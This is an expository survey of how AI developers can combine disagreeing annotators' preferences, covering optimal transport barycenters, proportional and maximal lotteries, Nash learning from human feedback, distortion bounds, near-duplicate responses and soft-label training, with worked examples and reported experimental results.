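Echenique and colleagues identify what a stable matching maximizes when preferences are aligned. Let $U$ be the value of a match to each partner. They consider a planner who chooses the matching with the highest average of

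$$\frac{e^{\alpha U}-1}{\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is close to zero, this is the average value. A very negative $\alpha$ makes the planner care almost entirely about the worst-off pairs, and a very large positive $\alpha$ almost entirely about the best-off ones. The stable matching corresponds to very large positive $\alpha$. In the rating example, with $U$ equal to minus each rater's cost, the planner switches from the barycenter's pairs to the stable pairs once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.23.

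This preference for good matches can lead to very different matches for similar people. Echenique and colleagues give an example in which two people have almost the same type, but one gets a partner less than 1 unit away while the other gets one more than 3 units away, because others have already taken the nearby partners. They compare this to Uber's early practice of sending each rider the nearest driver. Uber says this worked well for most riders but left others with long waits, so it now matches riders and drivers in batches to reduce the average wait.

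If the worst possible match counts as zero, a stable matching of pairs achieves at least half of the highest possible total value. The stable pairs in the rating example achieve 86%. For teams of $k$ people, the guarantee falls to $1/k$, which is only 1% for a team of a hundred annotators. If preferences are not aligned, a stable matching across three or more groups may not exist.

Fahli and Galichon (2026), in their survey *Optimal Transport in Economics*, explain why payments make such a difference. A payment is a loss to one person and an equal gain to another, so it cancels out when everyone's utilities are added. A pair can therefore divide its gains however it likes without changing the total, and competition leads to the matching with the highest total. Without payments, there may be no total that the market maximizes. They warn against assuming that a stable matching then solves a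 transport problem, and treat the result of Echenique and colleagues as a special case.

### Does the result carry over to annotators?

Developers usually pay annotators for their work, regardless of what the model learns from it. The rater who gave a 1 gets nothing extra when the target moves to 2.5. Even if a developer paid annotators to accept a compromise, it would also affect the model's users, who would receive nothing. A barycenter of ratings therefore has the same form as the market outcome but lacks the consent that makes the market outcome stable.

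Some research on language models does include payments, but for a different purpose. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes one model for several clients with different preferences. If the company simply maximizes the sum of the rewards they report, clients can usually gain by misreporting, so it needs to set prices that make honesty worthwhile. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses payments when combining the outputs of several parties' models. It contrasts this with RLHF, where developers assume that human labelers report their true preferences.

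Barycenters of ratings can have the same problem. If the raters at 2 report 1 instead, the barycenter moves from 2.5 and 3.5 to 2.5 and 3, which is closer to what they want. In Carlier and Ekeland's market, people reveal their preferences through their choices at the going payments rather than reporting them.

A developer also has to know the raters' costs, and squared distance is only an assumption. Suppose instead that a rater's cost is the plain distance, and that the second group pays the first 1 per point of the agreed rating. Everyone in the first group is then indifferent among all ratings at or above their own, and everyone in the second among all ratings at or below theirs. A pair's total cost is the distance between its members' own ratings, as long as they agree on a rating between the two. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 5 costs 3 per pair. Pairing 1 with 5 and 2 with 4 costs 4 and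 2, which also averages 3.

The linear pool, which keeps 1, 2, 4 and 5 at 25% each, is then also an equilibrium, with the same total cost as the barycenter. In some of its pairs, one member gets their own rating and the other moves the whole distance. Whether the market produces compromises or preserves the original ratings therefore depends on whether cost rises more than proportionally with distance.

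Fahli and Galichon distinguish between two uses of optimal transport. Some work uses it to model a real market, and the mathematics then describes actual prices. Other work uses it as a tool for comparing or averaging distributions, in which case researchers have to justify the measure of distance themselves. A barycenter of annotators' judgments is an example of the second use.

The costs must also be in comparable units. If the first group minds each departure twice as much as the second, the pairs meet at 2 and 3 instead of 2.5 and 3.5. In a market, people show how much they mind by how much they will pay, but ratings don't contain this information. Money is also an imperfect unit. Fahli and Galichon point out that the market counts everyone's welfare equally only because the model assumes an extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone.

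Another difficulty is that matching assumes equal group sizes. The running example has 45 supporters of A, 20 of B and 35 of C, so teams with one member from each group would run out of B's supporters after 20 teams. Neufeld and Xiang mention a standard remedy, adding dummy members who stand for not taking part, but this leaves some annotators out. A barycenter instead treats the groups as equally large and multiplies their costs by the weights 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35.

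With A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, every team then meets at 0.9, the barycenter found earlier. For each unit that the choice moves toward C, A's supporter must receive 0.81, of which C's supporter pays 0.77 and B's pays 0.04. A developer could instead make each annotator a separate group with a weight of 1/100. The groups are then equal and the point is the same, but there is only one team, so no annotator can switch to another.

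Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem justifies the barycenter only as the distribution with the lowest total cost. This is a utilitarian standard, like reward averaging, and it allows a large cost to one person if it saves others slightly more in total. In the market, payments can compensate that person. A developer who adopts the barycenter without payments still gets the lowest total cost but leaves each annotator uncompensated for their share of it.

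## Which distribution over responses is fair?

A barycenter requires someone to specify the distances between responses. Social choice theory also has rules that need only the annotators' rankings and return a probability for each response. For the hundred annotators, one such rule, the proportional lottery, gives A 45%, B 20% and C 35%, while another, the maximal lottery, gives B 100%. A rule that returns probabilities therefore need not represent each view in proportion to its support.

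### The proportional lottery and honest reporting

The proportional lottery picks an annotator at random and returns that person's first choice. Its main attraction is that nobody gains by lying. An annotator's report matters only if the lottery picks that annotator, and in that case they do best by reporting their true favorite.

Most rules lack this property. If the most common first choice wins, the 35 supporters of C do better by naming B, which then beats A by 55 to 45. Under the proportional lottery, the same lie would only move 35% of the probability from their favorite to their second choice.

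Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that few randomized rules have this property. As *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) states his theorem, any randomized rule under which nobody gains by lying is a mixture of unilateral rules, which use only one person's ranking, and duple rules, which only ever choose between two fixed options. For example, a duple rule might hold a majority vote between A and C and ignore B even if everyone ranks B first. If the rule must also never pick a response when everyone prefers some other one, it has to draw a person at random, with fixed probabilities, and pick that person's favorite. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) adds that the proportional lottery is the only such rule that treats everyone equally.

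The theorem assumes strict rankings, but annotators often find two responses equally good. As that paper's title indicates, the result does not extend to rankings with ties. Honesty matters more for some sources of feedback than for others. A paid annotator may not care what the model says, but an organized group of users who rate a chatbot's political answers probably does.

### Maximal lotteries

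A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Write $M(y,z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. Then $p$ is a maximal lottery if, for every distribution $q$,

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0.$$

We can also describe this as a zero-sum game. Two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The player whose response wins the majority vote gains the margin, and the other player loses the same amount. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing a response at random that guarantees at least breaking even on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that one always exists.

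In the running example, B beats A by 10 points and C by 30. A player who always chooses B never loses, and a player who sometimes chooses A or C loses to B on average. The maximal lottery therefore puts all its probability on B, as it does for any Condorcet winner.

It mixes when majorities form a cycle. Suppose the 35 supporters of C rank A second instead of B:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
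|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | A | B |
| 20 | B | C | A |

Now A beats B by 60 points, B beats C by 30, and C beats A by 10. Every response loses to another, so a player who always chose the same one could be exploited. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of A, B and C. To break even against each response, the lottery must satisfy

$$10c = 60b, \qquad 60a = 30c, \qquad 30b = 10a.$$

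The solution is 30% A, 10% B and 60% C. The first-choice shares are still 45%, 20% and 35%, so C gets far more than its share, and A and B get less than theirs. A maximal lottery's probabilities balance the pairwise margins and do not measure support.

This example also shows how people can manipulate the rule. If C's supporters really rank B second, they can create the cycle by lying about their ranking. The result then changes from always B to C 60% of the time, A 30% and B 10%. If they value C at 1, B at 0.2 and A at 0, the lie raises their average value from 0.2 to 0.62. If they value B at 0.8 instead, the lie lowers their average value from 0.8 to 0.68.

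### Training a model by Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same game to policies. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case chance of producing the preferred response:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. The developer trains a model of preferences between pairs instead of one score per response, so it can represent cyclic preferences. The developer then trains the policy by having it play against versions of itself. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers penalize both players for this drift, so the trained policy usually keeps some probability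 on responses that lose.

The same paper tested this on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons of colors. With the five people described earlier, three of whom like blue best, standard RLHF produced red almost every time and self-play produced blue. When the researchers removed green, which everyone ranked below red, RLHF switched to blue. With three equal groups in a cycle, self-play produced each color about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green even though the data favored no color. The experiment shows that training can find the maximal lottery when answers are single words and the people are simulated, but it does not test whether real people prefer the result.

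### Majority rule or proportional shares?

The case for maximal lotteries in *Jackpot!* rests on majority rule. If most people have the same favorite, the model should give it, and if one response beats every other, it is a natural consensus. The paper also cites a theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, who showed that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets probabilistic versions of the main conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown that no reasonable rule for ranking three or more options meets all of a short list of conditions, one of which is that the choice between two options should not depend on a third.

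*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Nash learning without a penalty for drift leads to the same preference collapse as RLHF. When opinion is almost evenly split, a tiny shift completely reverses the policy.

The running example is just as fragile. If six of C's 35 supporters change their second choice from B to A, A beats B by 51 to 49 and the majorities form a cycle. The maximal lottery goes from 100% B to 71% A, 24% B and 5% C, although nobody's first choice has changed. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses these lotteries to compare AI models, gives an example where a small change in the mix of users' languages changes the lottery, even though every majority still favors the same model. Its remedy is to choose the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible populations.

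Kim and colleagues want a rule that meets four conditions:

- **Monotonicity.** Moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favors it.
- **Population-proportional alignment.** Every response gets at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its first-choice share, where $\alpha$ is above zero and may depend on the population. Exact proportionality means $\alpha = 1$.
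- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group that misreports its rankings cannot push its favorite's probability above a limit that rises with the group's size. The limit reaches 100% only for a group that includes everyone.

The Borda rule meets only the first two conditions, and maximal lotteries meet only Pareto efficiency. The proportional lottery meets all four, but a developer who has only comparisons cannot compute it, because different first-choice shares can produce the same comparisons.

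Comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so its first-choice share $w_i$ cannot exceed its result in any comparison. The lowest of these results gives the tightest limit:

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to its limit, $\pi(y_i) = u_i / \sum_j u_j$. In the running example, the limits are 45%, 55% and 35%.

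| Response | Worst comparison ($u$) | First-choice share | Kim and colleagues' rule | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45%, against B and C | 45% | 33% | 0% |
| B | 55%, against A | 20% | 41% | 100% |
| C | 35%, against B | 35% | 26% | 0% |

The limits are exact for A and C but far too high for B, which gets twice its share. They add up to 1.35, so every response gets at least $1/1.35$, or 74%, of its first-choice share. A developer can calculate this guarantee without knowing the shares. With two responses, the limits add up to 1 and the match is exact. With $M$ responses, Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee more than $2/M$ for every population.

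The rule also restricts how much a group can gain by misreporting its ranking. If C's supporters falsely rank A second, the limits become 45%, 20% and 35%, and C rises from 26% to 35%. Under the maximal lottery, the same false ranking raises C from 0% to 60%.

No rule can satisfy both sides, because a rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner would always choose B here and give A no probability despite its 45 supporters. Kim and colleagues therefore offer a compromise, $\pi(y_i) \propto u_i\,e^{\kappa u_i}$. With $\kappa = 0$ this is their original rule, and as $\kappa$ grows it approaches a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. With $\kappa = 10$, B gets 72%, A 22% and C 6%.

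The methods were tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, with 100,000 simulated comparisons in each run. The win rate below is the chance that a random person prefers the movie a method picks to one picked uniformly at random.

| Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio of probability to first-choice share |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule, $\kappa = 0$ | 59.9% | 0.49 |

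A group that misreported its rankings raised its favorite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new rule with $\kappa = 1$. Kim and colleagues call the limits, which averaged 19% per movie, reasonably tight, but over 20 movies they add up to almost 380%, compared with 100% for the true shares.

The results were weaker for a language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. When 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colors, the new rule gave the worst-served color only 9% of its share, while direct preference optimization gave it almost nothing. The new rule's win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for direct preference optimization. On 52,000 general prompts, GPT-4.1 simulated people who wanted different styles of answer. The lowest ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50, and the win rate barely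 changed (84.0% against 84.8%). For people with different levels of expertise, the ratio was about 0.14 with the new rule and 0.13 without it.

These experiments cannot settle the dispute because win rate favors responses that most people like, while the ratio favors matching first choices. Proportional alignment also ignores how people feel about responses other than their first choice. In the running example, the target is the same whether A's supporters find B almost perfect or almost worthless, even though this strongly affects whether they would prefer getting B every time to a lottery.

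### How much average welfare can a rule lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) judge rules by how satisfied people are on average. They divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility the rule achieves. A rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and 2 means the rule may achieve only half the highest possible average utility.

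The table uses the earlier values for the hundred annotators, in which a first choice is worth 1, a last choice is worth 0, and C is worth 0.2 to B's supporters. It gives the ratio for two values that B could have for the supporters of A and C.

| Value of B to supporters of A and C | Best average | Maximal lottery | Proportional lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 (always A) | 0.36, ratio 1.25 | 0.41, ratio 1.09 |
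| 0.8 | 0.84 (always B) | 0.84, ratio 1.00 | 0.51, ratio 1.66 |

The rankings are identical in both rows, so each lottery assigns the same probabilities in both. The proportional lottery does better when second choices are nearly worthless and much worse when they are nearly as good as first choices.

To get general bounds, Gölz and colleagues assume that every person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by a Bradley–Terry model of their own. A person who values two responses at $u$ and $v$ prefers the first with probability $\sigma(\eta(u-v))$, where a higher $\eta$ means more reliable choices. They consider one prompt, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can take any form. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

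$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

If people pick their worst possible response over their best only 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

The loss is unavoidable because strong preferences barely show in comparisons. Suppose 2.3% of people value a special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. With $\eta = 4.6$, the minority picks the special response 99% of the time and the majority picks it 49% of the time. Across the whole population, it wins about 50% of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with each other, so no rule can identify the special response from comparisons. Yet its average value is 0.023, compared with just under 0.01 for each of the others.

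Nash learning reaches the bound exactly, so no rule has a better guarantee. The proof compares the curve $\sigma$ with straight lines. For $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}.$$

Let $u$ be the value of a response drawn from the maximal lottery and $v$ the value of one drawn from the best policy. The maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with any other distribution, so the left side cannot be negative on average. The average value of the maximal lottery is therefore at least $4\ell$ times that of the best policy, which gives the bound of $1/(4\ell)$ above.

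Bradley–Terry training has weaker guarantees than Nash learning. Without a limit on drift, it selects the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's bound, or about 5.5 when $\eta = 4.6$. For large $\eta$, its distortion is at least about $\eta$, twice that of Nash learning. With a limit on drift, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, while Nash learning keeps its original guarantee relative to the best policy within the same limit.

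The exponential case requires an unusual mismatch between the compared responses and the starting model. Almost all comparisons involve one popular response that the starting model hardly ever produces, and the trained policy can't drift far enough from that model to produce it often. The policy must therefore choose between two other responses, whose scores reflect how often each beats the popular one and not which of them people prefer. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* proved that the loss can nearly vanish when the compared responses come from the starting model itself, so the bounds for RLHF show what can happen when comparisons are badly chosen, not how large the loss typically is.

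The guarantee for Nash learning also disappears as choices become perfectly reliable, because $\eta$ and the bound then grow without limit. The guarantee covers only average utility, and Gölz and colleagues call a high average necessary but not sufficient for a diverse population.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show that Nash learning raised average welfare across a population but lowered it for several groups within it. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and compared each method with the best single lottery for each of six overlapping groups, including the whole population. All lotteries had to stay fairly close to an even mix. For the worst-served group, welfare under the best lottery averaged 1.28 times welfare under Nash learning and 1.12 times welfare under the even mix.

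The alternative keeps one lottery for each group and gives each person a mixture of their groups' lotteries. It updates those lotteries after the person's single comparison. This reduced the worst ratio to 1.08. The groups were chosen partly because their tastes differed from the average, so the gain may be smaller for other groupings.

In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst ratio was 1.07 with group lotteries, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with the even mix, which gave two false answers a combined third of the probability. If two equally common groups each value only their own favorite of two responses, any one lottery used for everyone has an average value of one half, while a system that knows each user's group can achieve 1. Serving everyone the same distribution therefore causes some unfairness,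 whichever distribution is chosen.

### Near-duplicate responses

A fair rule should not reward an opinion for having many versions. In a Bradley–Terry model, however, adding a paraphrase of B breaks the tie between A and C, as shown earlier. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that a new response very close to an existing one get nearly the same score as that response and hardly change the other scores. They prove that standard reward learning does not meet this requirement.

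Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two paraphrases then split the region that one would have had alone. If B and its paraphrase each get half of B's original weight, C's average result returns to 45% and it ties with A again. Embeddings can place essays on opposite sides of an issue close together, so the weighting may also treat opposing views as partial duplicates and reduce the influence of both.

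Maximal lotteries handle exact copies well, since the copies share the original's probability. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are. In the cyclic example, suppose someone adds a version of C that does equally well against A and B, and 51 of the 100 annotators prefer it to the original. The new version gets all of C's 60%, and the original gets nothing. This matters little if both express the same opinion, because that opinion still gets 60%.

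The proportional lottery also preserves an opinion's total share. If A's 45 supporters split between two versions of A, the versions together still get 45%. (If the developer instead picked the most common first choice, the split would make C win.) But every long response is unique, so someone has to decide which texts express the same opinion before anyone can check the shares.

Kim and colleagues' rule lacks this protection. Suppose there are two equally popular versions of A. Each still gets 45% against B and C and 50% against the other version, so each has a limit of 45%. Their combined probability is 50%, up from 33% for A alone. With ten versions it reaches 83%, although A's supporters are still 45% of the annotators. A developer who wants proportional shares from comparisons therefore needs to group similar responses first, or calculate the limits for opinions instead of texts.

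### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

Duplicates are one way in which the set of compared responses affects the outcome. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the general problem with identity preference optimization, a relative of direct preference optimization. It maximizes the chance of beating a response drawn from a sampling distribution $\mu$, with the usual penalty for drift. In the notation used so far, the solution is

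$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_z \mu(z)\,P(y \succ z)\Big).$$

The sum is the Borda score of $y$ when the developer draws alternatives from $\mu$. In the example with five people and three colors, red has the highest score if the developer draws all colors equally often. Blue, the majority's favorite, has the highest score if green makes up less than a fifth of the draws. Drawing green more often raises red's score relative to blue's because everyone prefers red to green, while only three of the five prefer blue to green.

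Chen and colleagues prove more generally that no fixed sampling distribution puts the Condorcet winner first in every population that has one, but for each such population, some distribution does. Suitable distributions draw popular responses more often, but the developer must already know something about people's preferences to choose one.

Drawing popular responses more often can also make the policy less varied. When preferences follow a consistent order, as in a Bradley–Terry model, this sampling can widen the gaps between the best responses' scores. The effect can build up if developers train in rounds, starting each round from the latest model and asking people to compare its outputs. The policy eventually gives the top response almost every time if the order is consistent. If preferences instead form a symmetric three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability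 of one third, but the policy can circle around this mixture without settling on it.

Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from human scores of four responses per prompt. They found collapse in prompts with a consistent order and oscillation in prompts with cycles. Both effects grew stronger with weaker penalties or more reliance on the latest model. Only 118 prompts had cycles, while 4,924 had a consistent order. The cycles may be partly artificial, because the researchers compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality.

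Mixing in comparisons from an older, more varied model does not prevent collapse if each round starts from the latest policy. Keeping some weight on the original model prevents complete collapse, but with a weak enough penalty the policy still comes arbitrarily close to giving a single response.

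## Does training on the full spread of answers work better than training on the majority?

When a task has a fixed list of answers, such as labels, ratings or survey options, researchers can compare the share of annotators who chose each answer with a model's predictions, without having to decide which texts express the same opinion. In most such experiments, training on these shares brings predictions much closer to the annotators' distribution than training on majority labels does, but makes little difference to how often the model picks the majority label.

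### Three ways to use every label

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. Let $p_k$ be the share of annotators who chose label $k$ for an item, and $q_k$ the model's probability for that label. Soft-label training minimizes the cross-entropy

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the annotators' shares exactly.

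Suppose the hundred annotators in the running example label the prompt with their favorite response. A prediction of 45% A, 20% B and 35% C has a loss of 1.05. Equal thirds have a loss of 1.10, and 98% A, 1% B and 1% C has a loss of 2.54. Training on the most common label instead uses the loss $-\log q_A$, which is lowest when the model gives A 100%.

Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the KL divergence would not bring back the single label, although Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that it would. They say that shares of 60%, 30% and 10% would lead to a prediction of 100% for the first answer, but the swapped divergence is 0.51 for that prediction and zero for the true shares. It favors a single peak only when a model cannot represent the shares, and a classifier can represent any shares over a fixed list of answers.

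The second method trains on each annotation separately. For a single label $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for label $k$ is $q_k - 1$ if $k = y$ and $q_k$ otherwise. Averaged over all the annotators, this is $q_k - p_k$, the same as for soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* uses this to prove that training on randomly drawn single labels minimizes the same expected loss as soft-label training, with more noise on the items that divide annotators. The methods can still differ if some items have more annotations than others, because an item with ten separate labels counts ten times as much as an item with one.

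A developer can also give the network one output per annotator and average the outputs to get the shares. This preserves information about who disagrees with whom, but it needs enough labels from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) points out that annotators of GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in online comments, each labeled from 3 to 4,800 items. The developer can instead learn an embedding for each annotator and feed it to the network along with the text. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), this works for thousands of annotators who each labeled only a few items.

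### Soft labels compared with majority labels

Singh and colleagues trained the same small classifiers on the full spread of answers and on the majority answer, using three datasets. ChaosNLI has 3,113 natural language inference items with 100 annotators each. POPQUORN has 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness by about seven people. The third dataset has 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, selected to include many ambiguous ones, with about 50 annotators each. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran a similar comparison on ChaosNLI but fine-tuned a whole language model. In the table, a lower divergence means the predictions are closer to the share of annotators who chose each answer.

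| Experiment | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Singh and colleagues, POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Singh and colleagues, CIFAR-10H | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| Kohli, ChaosNLI | 76.9% | 77.8% | 0.226 | 0.136 |

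Soft labels reduced the divergence in every experiment, by 13% to 40%. (Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but the figures for their three datasets average about 20%.) The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only in the first row.

Soft labels might help simply by making a model less confident about everything. Kohli tested this with label smoothing, which needs no extra annotators. It moves a fixed amount of probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. The best version reduced the divergence to 0.175, achieving more than half of the improvement that soft labels gave.

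But smoothing did not teach the model which items people disagree about. The correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the annotators' answers was 0.49 with majority labels, 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing and 0.64 with soft labels. The heaviest smoothing came closer to the annotators' answers than soft labels did on the most disputed third of the items (0.143 against 0.167), but it was more than twice as far off on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121).

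Results on all 10,000 CIFAR-10H images are similar. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, the loss against the annotators' shares was 0.73 with majority labels and 0.51 with either soft labels or sampled single labels. Accuracy rose by only about one point, from 85.7% to about 87%. Shuffling the label distributions among the images cut accuracy to 12%, close to chance for ten labels. With only five votes per image, single labels did slightly better than soft labels (a loss of about 0.56 against 0.59). Both methods have the same expected training loss, so this gain must come from the path that training takes, though the comparison used just five runs per setting.

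Training on the full spread of answers (soft labels) improves accuracy more when the items are more ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) had people relabel images, then trained models on either the majority labels or the soft labels from those new annotations. Soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on a deliberately ambiguous set but much less on MNIST, a standard set of mostly clear handwritten digits. When annotators nearly all agree, the two kinds of label are almost the same, so the extra annotations add little.

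More elaborate methods have not clearly helped. Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports that in their results, soft labels and separate annotations beat the more complex methods. The 2026 paper also cautions that matching the annotators' distribution is not the same as making good decisions. The share of annotators who chose each label can still inform a decision, for example if a website wants to review any post that at least 30% of people would find offensive.

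### Why majority labels cannot test a distribution

In the running example, 55 of the 100 annotators prefer B to A. A model that gives B a probability of 55% and a model that gives it 99% both pick the majority's choice, so they have the same accuracy, although only the first matches the annotators' split.

When models are tested only against majority labels, scores that use the model's confidence are more misleading, because they penalize a model for matching the annotators' shares. If the recorded label is "B", the logarithmic loss is 0.60 for a model that gives B a probability of 55% and 0.01 for one that gives it 99%. Kohli measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it picks the majority label. The error was 0.036 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.098 for the one trained on soft labels, even though the second was much closer to the annotators.

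Researchers instead measure the distance between the two distributions. KL divergence has the drawback that it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that even one annotator chose. Three common alternatives are:

- **Total variation distance**, $\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, which is the amount of probability on the wrong labels.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence**, $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$ with $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$, which is always finite.
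- **Wasserstein distance**, which for ratings one point apart is $\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$, where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares at or below rating $k$. This version uses the plain distance that mass moves, not its square.

These measures can rank different predictions as best. Suppose half the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5. The Jensen–Shannon figures use base-2 logarithms, so their maximum is 1.

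| Prediction | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| Everyone at 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Half at 2, half at 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 20% at each rating | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.8 |

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence give the best score to the first prediction, which leaves out half the annotators. They also score the third as completely wrong, although it captures the split and misses each rating by only one point. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, prefer Wasserstein distance for surveys because it accounts for the order of the answers. But in this example it gives the best score to an even spread, which predicts that 60% of the annotators gave ratings that nobody gave.

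Rescaled scores can make a poor match look good. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1. On questions from the World Values Survey, GPT-5 had the highest average score of the models they tested, 0.86. By comparison, if people's answers on a five-point scale are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a model that always gives the middle answer scores 0.80. Scores like these are hard to interpret without a simple baseline. They use the average distribution of all countries as theirs, and it matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1, the model they examined most closely, did.

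### Predicting each annotator first

Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the LeWiDi-2025 competition, which tested several approaches on the same data. The three systems ranked highest overall predicted individual annotators' labels, then counted them to get the share of each label. The winning system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while information such as age and gender made almost no difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who placed second, also used examples of each annotator's labels. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, they add that training directly on label distributions deserves more attention.

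Results on the competition's irony dataset support them. The dataset has 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages, and the score was the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The overall winner scored 0.422, and a system that predicted the shares directly tied with it at 0.428. A baseline that gave every item the same distribution scored 0.518.

Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder. Always guessing the most common label was wrong for 31.6% of the individual irony judgments, and the best system was wrong for 28.9%. No other team did significantly better than this baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in the test had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well these systems predict the labels of new annotators.

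### Ratings of chatbot responses

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining conflicting ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. An average of 3.1 people rated each response, and they disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

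The researchers made five versions of the toxicity ratings and used each to fine-tune seven language models by direct preference optimization. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses.

| How the developer handled disagreement | Change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
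| Used one rater per response | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

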